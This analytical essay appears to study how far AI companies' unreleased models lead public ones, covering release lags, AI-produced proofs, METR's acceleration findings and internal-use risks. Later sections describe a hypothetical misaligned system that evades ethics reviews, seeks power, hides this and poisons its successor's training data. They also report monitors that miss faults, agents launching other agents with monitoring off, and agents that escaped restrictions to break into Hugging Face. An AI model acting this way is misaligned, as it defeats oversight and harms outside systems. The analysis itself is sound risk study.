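o3's lead over the best public model shrank between its announcement and its release. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best public model was OpenAI's own o1, which scores 142.3. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scores 146.8, 4.5 points more. Shortly before that release, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that scores about 144, which cut the lead to under 3 points.

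These figures assume that the internal model was as good as the one the company later sold. It may have been weaker, if the company kept training it, or stronger, if the company then made it smaller or added safeguards. The intervals are also wide. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, 114.6 to 132.7, includes its estimate for GPT-3.5. The method's big advantage over a leak or a rumour is that anyone can repeat the test on the released model, but they can do so only once the gap has closed.

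### Published estimates

The most common guess in online discussions is that internal models are about six months ahead. People who repeat it seldom give a calculation, and they may simply be applying the delay before GPT-4's release to every model since. Others reply that companies lead by that much only in particular fields, such as olympiad mathematics. Outsiders can also check indirectly by looking at whether a company's engineers choose to use a competitor's public coding tool, since they would have little reason to if their own internal tool were six months ahead.

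Buck and Anders's estimate of 2.5 months is better supported, but it measures something different. Epoch AI's four-month figure for open-weight models excludes internal models. METR saw Anthropic's internal scores, which are better evidence than any outsider has, but it was measuring the speed of progress rather than the size of the gap. Anthropic also removed from the public version of its report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

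*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post by the AI Futures Project, does not estimate the gap. The four months it gives for Mythos is the time since Anthropic staff first used that one model. The AI Futures Project argues that delaying a public release is harmful unless the company also slows its own development and internal use, because society otherwise has less time to understand what is coming. It would have preferred Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training it.

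For 2026, one to four months seems a better guess than six for the gap between serious internal use and general release. This estimate covers general-purpose models that a company eventually sells, not models like Model 2 or research systems built for a single field. Fable 5 is near the top of the range. Astra's lag was at least four weeks, so it probably falls somewhere in the middle.

### Have lags grown or shrunk since 2023?

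The lags in the table seem to shrink, from about seven months for GPT-4 to four weeks for Astra. Part of that decline comes from the choice of dates, because GPT-4's lag starts at the end of pretraining and Astra's starts at a public warning. The two can't be compared fairly because the date Astra's pretraining ended isn't public.

Lags probably did become shorter between 2023 and early 2026. When OpenAI finished GPT-4, it had no close competitor, so it could wait to release the model. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months, because rivals would take its customers.

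Since then, the evidence has been more mixed. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, governments intervened in the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI delayed Astra. By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release future frontier models at all. Companies may still release the models they sell faster than OpenAI released GPT-4, but a growing number of models are never released.

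A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller capability gap. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That implies an earlier rate of roughly 7 points a year. At that rate, GPT-4's seven-month lag equaled about 4 points of average progress. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances that far in less than four months. If METR's 1.9-fold acceleration applied on top of that, it would take about two months.

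Competition has kept lags short, but that pressure may not last. Buck and Anders expect a company to feel less pressure to release its models if they start to speed up its research and it becomes confident of its lead. Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth thought companies would release them. Some interviewees thought the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting would make such models hard to keep secret.

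## What do results in mathematics and cryptography show about unreleased models?

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced three major results from models that the public could not use. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In November an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude, and ten days later Anthropic published a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some modern encryption. Computer checks have confirmed the proofs. But a proof depends on the money and help a model had as well as on its ability, so a proof alone doesn't show how much better the model is than one on sale.

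### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit, or "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, then shrinks and speeds up, while the total energy stays finite.

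OpenAI had been training the model only since 28 August, and it switched the agents to a newer version during the attempt. It called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" but gave no score for either. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the attempt began. Astra spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. ANI's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) mistakenly credits Astra with the proof itself.

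OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up even without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working in it, and it succeeded 88 hours after the first agents had started.

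A month later OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results. The same model produced them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. At first, only 127 of the solved problems had computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts that lacked such proofs.

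### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some simple exceptions. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread as evenly as they could be.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it on 20 November. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof of the original hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

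In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says only that Alpöge used "an internal AI model". Mills calls it an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Anthropic had at least three unreleased models in early November, and one of these or another variant may have produced the proof. Neither description includes a comparison with the public Claude models.

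Anthropic had tried the same problem in the summer. Its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related question, raising the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Staff gave it little help beyond encouragement, such as telling it to "believe in yourself" after a first run failed. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the model coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens. At Anthropic's price for Fable output, $50 per million tokens, that would cost about $1,550.

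The model changed between the failure in August and the proof in November, but Alpöge also supplied the approach in November. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

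### The lattice results

Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards designed to resist future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use "structured" lattices, which have extra regularity. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than any earlier method, but only for enormous keys. The other three raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

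An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/10) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). For a key of size 1,024, the old attack takes about 2^102 steps and the new one takes 2^1000, which is hopeless. For a key of size 65,536, the old attack takes about 2^6554 steps and the new one takes 2^4096, which is far fewer but still impossible to carry out.

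These formulas are invented, but the real attack has the same weakness. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 researchers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. The panel also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack.

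ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's full statement, which attributes the findings to "unreleased Claude models" but doesn't specify how many there were or how they compare with public ones.

An older model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already done original work in the field. In July, Anthropic published an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that one of its researchers had developed with the model. The lattice results may be a bigger achievement, but there is no common scale for comparing the two. Of the three autumn results, the lattice work therefore provides the least evidence about the gap.

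### What else could explain the results?

A company's better result reflects a capability gap only if it comes from a better model. The company can also get a better result by spending more on computing, giving the model more expert help, or trying many problems and announcing the ones it solves.

| Result | Computing power | Human guidance | Problems tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents; 88 hours; 130 billion output tokens | Staff divided up the work and passed ideas between groups | All open Millennium problems and some others |
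| OpenAI's October results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average | One prompt in nearly all cases | About 4,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | An expert supplied the approach and steered | Not disclosed |
| Lattice cryptography | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Not given; Anthropic published the "most impactful" papers |

**Computing power.** At Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. Willison puts the cost of the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems at $15 million. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the real cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Hardly any mathematicians could spend that much on a public model, so some of OpenAI's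 apparent lead may come from its budget.

The Euler proof needed far less computation. If its agents produced text at the same rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, 100 of them working for 50 hours would have used about 740 million tokens, which would cost roughly $37,000 at Astra's price. The estimate is rough, but a university department could afford that sum for a famous problem.

The October results are the best evidence that the model itself mattered. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent produced nearly all of them from a single prompt. A subscriber can get three hours of thinking from ChatGPT Pro. Failed attempts also used computing time, and if all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing per group of results, which is still far less than the Navier–Stokes effort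 took.

If Astra could do as well for the same money, its subscribers should have been solving many old problems by October. If they weren't, that would be weak evidence that it couldn't, because Astra had been on sale for just a month and few subscribers had a list of 4,000 open problems to try.

**Human guidance.** Staff gave different groups of Navier–Stokes agents different versions of the question, asking some for a proof that blowup is impossible and others for a proof that it can happen. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

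The problem was also closer to a solution than its age suggests. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build a blowup out of infinitely many layers of well-behaved solutions, but the force this required was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The model still had to take a step that experts had not managed, but it did not have to solve a 90-year-old problem from scratch.

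The source of some of the ideas is also disputed. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If it did, the model had an unmeasured amount of help from the two mathematicians.

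Human guidance mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says Claude clearly wasn't working autonomously and that Alpöge's years of preparation helped steer it. Alpöge has not published the prompts or the computing budget. The proof shows what an exceptional number theorist can do with an internal model. A mathematician without that background might have made no progress with it, and we don't know how far Alpöge would have got with a public model.

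**Choosing what to announce.** Announcing only selected results can make a model look more reliable than it is, as with the olympiad medal in 2025, though it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade, and said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

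OpenAI disclosed more in October. Dividing 372 groups of results by about 4,000 problems gives a success rate of roughly 9%, though one group can contain several related results. OpenAI has not listed the problems the model failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) counts 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking among the successes, so not all of them were minor.

A success rate measures the gap only when it can be compared with another model's rate on the same problems. If Astra, given the same prompt and the same 4,000 problems, solved 300 of them, the unreleased model would be only slightly ahead, but if Astra solved 20, the gap would be very large. OpenAI's announcement of 372 groups is consistent with either result.

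### Has a public model done the same?

The cleanest test would be to give a public model the same problem and resources as the unreleased one. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any of the three autumn results or for the October collection, and the closest comparisons all differ from it in some important way.

After almost a year of slow progress with AI tools, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof by 22 August that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents needed about 50 hours to prove blow-up without any force, which is a stronger result because zero also counts as a smooth force. This suggests that OpenAI's new model was better than the tools the pair had been using. But OpenAI also had far more computing power, and it started after hearing that somebody had made a breakthrough.

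In November the pair went further than OpenAI by proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. Tao describes a method for Navier–Stokes that starts from an approximate solution found by computer, whereas OpenAI's proof was analytical. He says both proofs made heavy use of AI but doesn't name the models. If they were public, then public models caught up in this area of mathematics within eleven weeks. But Alpöge was using an internal Claude model for the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time.

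Public models can help solve open problems. Mathematicians using Meta's Muse Spark through its ordinary chat window solved five, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). A new theorem therefore does not by itself show that a company has a better unreleased model. However, these mathematicians were experts who co-wrote the papers, whereas OpenAI's October model usually worked from one prompt.

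The ten August results are the best evidence of how long such a lead lasts. They came from an internal version of Astra, and Astra reached subscribers about five weeks later. The public then had a model of roughly the same ability, unless OpenAI changed it a lot before the release. Outsiders could have tested it on the same ten problems, but the answers were already online, so they would have had to make sure it couldn't look them up.

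The lag for the Navier–Stokes model is longer. OpenAI's agents were using it on 1 September, and on 24 November, twelve weeks later, Mills still described the model behind the October results as unreleased. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI was working towards a release but had given no date. Twelve weeks is within the usual range for a general-purpose model, so we need not assume that OpenAI was years ahead.

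OpenAI's internal model was probably much better at mathematics than Astra in September. The main evidence is that it solved so many problems in October with so little help. The published results don't show how much better it was, and they can't be generalized to work that is harder to check by computer. The Riemann and lattice results show that Anthropic also had very capable unreleased models, but they can't be used to measure how far ahead of Fable those models were.

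OpenAI could measure its own gap fairly easily. It still has the 4,000 problems, the prompt and a version of Astra from before the answers were public, so it could run that version without internet access and publish both models' success rates. An independent advisory group on AI and mathematics has already urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed part of that advice in October, but it apparently gave no figures for Astra on the same problems.

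## Does using the best models internally widen the gap?

OpenAI and Anthropic use their unreleased models to build the next generation of models. If this speeds up research, the companies will have new models sooner, but the public may wait as long as before for each release, which would widen the gap. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the speedup was compounding.

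### The feedback argument

A company's staff get a new model before anyone else. They use it to write code, run experiments and prepare training data, so they finish the next model sooner. That model is better at the same work and shortens the development of the one after it too. Customers still get each model after the usual delay for testing and safeguards.

The capability gap is roughly the release lag times the rate of progress, so if the lag stays fixed, the gap grows when progress speeds up. Suppose the release lag stays at 3 months, each new model is 6 points better than the last, the first takes 6 months to build, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

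| Model | Months to build | Points gained per month | Average gap at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 points |
| Second | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 points |
| Third | 3.8 | 1.6 | 4.7 points |
| Fourth | 3.1 | 2.0 | 5.9 points |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 points |

The gap has more than doubled by the fifth model. The company finishes that model before the fourth goes on sale, so the public is sometimes two models behind.

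This pattern can't continue forever. If every model took 20% less time to build than the last, the company would build infinitely many within 30 months. The pattern could stop because improvements get harder to find. If each model speeds up research by 25% but the next one needs 25% more research, the building time stays the same and so does the gap. The feedback widens the gap only while the speedup from the models grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

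Stix and colleagues give a similar calculation. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later. In their example, a company's AI system raises this to nine times a year. The company then makes a year's progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. This doubles the rate of progress, although they call it a tripling. With a three-month lag, the company's private algorithms would be about 1.3 times as efficient as its public ones at the old pace and 1.7 times at the new one.

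### Slow experiments and scarce chips

AI doesn't speed up every part of research equally, and the slowest parts limit the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If coding takes half of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. In the example above, progress would level off at 2 points a month and the gap at 6 points.

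An experiment that needs thousands of chips for three weeks still takes three weeks to run, even if an AI wrote the code in a minute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists computing power as a limit on progress that may matter more as other obstacles disappear. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models, which suggests that they already had many experiments waiting for chips.

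Amdahl's law also makes the last steps of automation the most valuable. If AI does 80% of the work instantly, research can go at most five times as fast, but at 90% the limit is ten times. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this will push companies to remove people from the remaining steps. It cites Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would not make research five times as fast, because employees can run several sessions at once, but a company in a hurry would still try to reduce it.

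### What code and agent counts reveal

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up are well below the tenfold increase that this share might suggest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

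Writing code is only part of research, and people write more code when it takes less effort. One reader commenting on an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, said that a team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. The amount of code can therefore rise much faster than the number of useful discoveries.

A better measure is how much of a task the AI does on its own. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Anthropic found no category of this work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

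OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had met this goal. Until June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and by November for 5.7. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

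Those figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much the agents help. OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown. OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gave no overall figure for the speedup.

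### Why METR rejected Anthropic's February argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", mainly because Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, was far from able to do all of the research itself. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate.

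Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so estimates of 1% and 45% counted as the same answer.

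Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant problem in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also thought the result could be biased because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and because employees could see from the survey's title what Anthropic would use it for.

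METR's objection to Anthropic's reasoning matters more for the capability gap. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that a model can speed up research enormously without doing that. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Outsiders cannot get that second kind of evidence for a model used only inside the company.

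### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next investigation examined acceleration directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

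METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier pace. The results depend heavily on what METR measured:

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| The same growth under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
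| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

The employees' figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the figure very weak evidence. It could still be true of individuals, but by Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speed-up on about 55% of the work would only double the pace of the whole company.

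METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement on other tasks.

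METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, so the speed-up came well before full automation, as METR had warned it could.

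At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, a three-month lag produces a gap of 3.4 points. At 1.9 times that pace, the gap is 6.5 points, with a range of 5 to 9.5 points across METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. These estimates are calculated from the pace of progress and hold only if the lag stays at three months.

It is less clear whether the acceleration will continue. The Indian Express reports that METR found AI's share of the effect had grown over time, and that employees' estimates of their productivity had doubled since they began using Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that published estimates of the speed-up also rose, from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to 1.9 in METR's report six weeks later. But METR's estimate was higher partly because it included newer, unreleased models. A single jump to a faster but steady pace would also fit most of this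 evidence.

METR saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

The strongest contrary evidence concerns research where success is hard to check. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment with two unpublished AI papers. Researchers gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the paper's original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short on the open-ended research. Two papers are a small sample, and a company's best internal agents may do better. Still, the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents do little of the high-level planning.

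Anthropic expects the effect to grow. In a November document for investors, it said it might soon meet its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests this warning could have come earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

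### A misaligned model that shapes its successors

Faster research would be dangerous if the model doing it had aims its developer didn't intend. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical system whose task is to "improve AI R&D". It first cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more freedom and computing power. It then finds that it can succeed by working around obstacles, such as ethics reviews and people who want to change its goal. Because training rewards success, the system learns to do this more often. Eventually it seeks power and hides this from its developers.

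Such a system could slip altered examples into its successor's training data or weaken the tests meant to catch the problem. The successor would inherit its aims and be more able to pursue them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". It could begin without a sharp acceleration in research, but faster research would leave people less time to notice it.

The companies have already created some of the conditions for this. Their models write most of the code, and AI systems do most of the checking. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automatic monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The monitors still check the rest, but they could easily miss a fault that they share with the model they are monitoring.

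Tests may also miss a badly behaved model. Standard alignment tests failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to behave badly, from ordinary models. OpenAI has reported agents that launched other agents with monitoring switched off. People may also approve bad proposals even when they have the final say. In 86% of cases in one Anthropic trial, participants chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting.

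Nobody has documented a model deliberately passing hidden aims to its successor during a company's normal work. To do this, a model would need to keep the same aim across many separate sessions and get it into the training process in a form that survived later training and testing. Anthropic's February report points out that models could also cause serious harm through innocent mistakes in important work. Such mistakes could also produce a flawed successor, which seems easier to imagine with current models.

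Pistillo and colleagues also overstate how far companies have handed decisions over to AI. In their summary, they treat the 26% of work that Claude leads as a sign that companies are handing over decisions about safety and release. By Anthropic's definition, people still approve the results of that work, and Pistillo and colleagues later acknowledge that people still make the major decisions. They also write that companies expect to remove people from the process completely in 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

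### Power in the hands of one company

In Stix and colleagues' other scenario, a company's internal AI does exactly what its owners want and improves so quickly that competitors can't keep up. Because the gains come from better software, the company doesn't need conspicuous new data centres, and governments that track chips may not notice. The company could then use its AI workforce to enter other industries and outcompete businesses that depend on human staff.

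This economic power could become political in two ways. Governments might come to depend on the company's AI for intelligence, cyber operations or advice, which would give the company influence that nobody voted for. Or a few people could seize power deliberately. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to a new model and use it in place of the soldiers and officials.

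Anthropic takes part of this seriously, warning in its February report that automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries, even if people remain in control of the AI. Pistillo and colleagues quote a passage from May in which the company wrote that an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors.

The claim that outsiders could miss an acceleration has some support, since Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. But METR found it, with the company's permission, and published the main conclusion. An acceleration large enough to make one company dominant would also be harder than a doubling to hide from employees, customers and rivals.

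The rest of the scenario is conjecture. Doubling the pace of research doesn't put a company permanently ahead if its competitors are speeding up too, and there is no evidence that any developer has tried to use an internal model to take political power. The scenario is still worth planning for because the warning signs might be weak and the damage hard to undo, but the research figures from 2026 provide little evidence about how likely it is.

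### What could keep the gap small

Competition has so far limited every lead that outsiders could measure. OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits within five months of that model's announcement. If several companies use AI to speed up their research by similar amounts, none of them will necessarily pull ahead of the others. Public models could still fall further behind the companies' internal ones, unless competition for customers keeps release delays short.

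Ideas also spread, through published papers, employees who change jobs, and models that competitors can buy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly on these grounds, saying that explaining what was behind the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company has little reason to hide methods that competitors couldn't copy. But secrecy can slow copying, as can safeguards such as those in Claude Fable 5, which restrict help with building frontier models.

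Money may be the strongest pressure on developers to release their best models, because customers pay for many of the chips that research needs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that the article covers. A developer that stopped selling its best models would put that income at risk when it needs more computing power for research.

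Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to weaken because income from customers may eventually look small compared with the value of using a model privately to reach far more powerful AI first. Investors, rather than customers, might then pay for the chips. The pressure could also weaken more gradually if a company sold models good enough to keep its customers and saved the best ones for research.

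If the pressure continues, companies can offset faster progress by releasing models sooner. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have to cut a three-month lag to about seven weeks to keep the gap the same size. AI could help with some of the engineering and testing before a release, but outside reviews and trials with early customers still take time. A shorter lag also wouldn't narrow the gap created by models such as Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to sell.

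## Is a model safer inside the company than in public use?

Criminals cannot misuse a model that only its developer's staff can reach, which is the main safety argument for keeping a model internal. But a model can also do harm while its developer is training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test, and within two weeks Anthropic and the UK's AISI reported incidents of their own.

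Whether withholding makes a model safer therefore depends on the risk. The table compares keeping a model internal with selling access to it behind safeguards:

| Risk | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Falls sharply, because outsiders cannot send the model requests |
| Theft of the weights | Changes little, because the weights are on the company's servers either way |
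| Harmful actions by the model | Falls in customers' systems, but stays the same in training and testing |
| Flaws the company has missed | Rises, because far fewer people use the model |
| A public unprepared for the model's abilities | Rises, because people learn about them later |

If a developer published the weights, nobody would need to steal them, but the developer could no longer block misuse or withdraw the model.

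### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of them, called Internal Model 1, was mainly responsible for the break-in. It is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

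OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it ran them without the full safeguards that customers' versions have. It intended the agents to work separately and without free internet access, but they got around both restrictions. When they got stuck on the test, they looked for answers on other companies' systems. They took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

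OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and a team at the company saw signs of this before the end of the month. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later.

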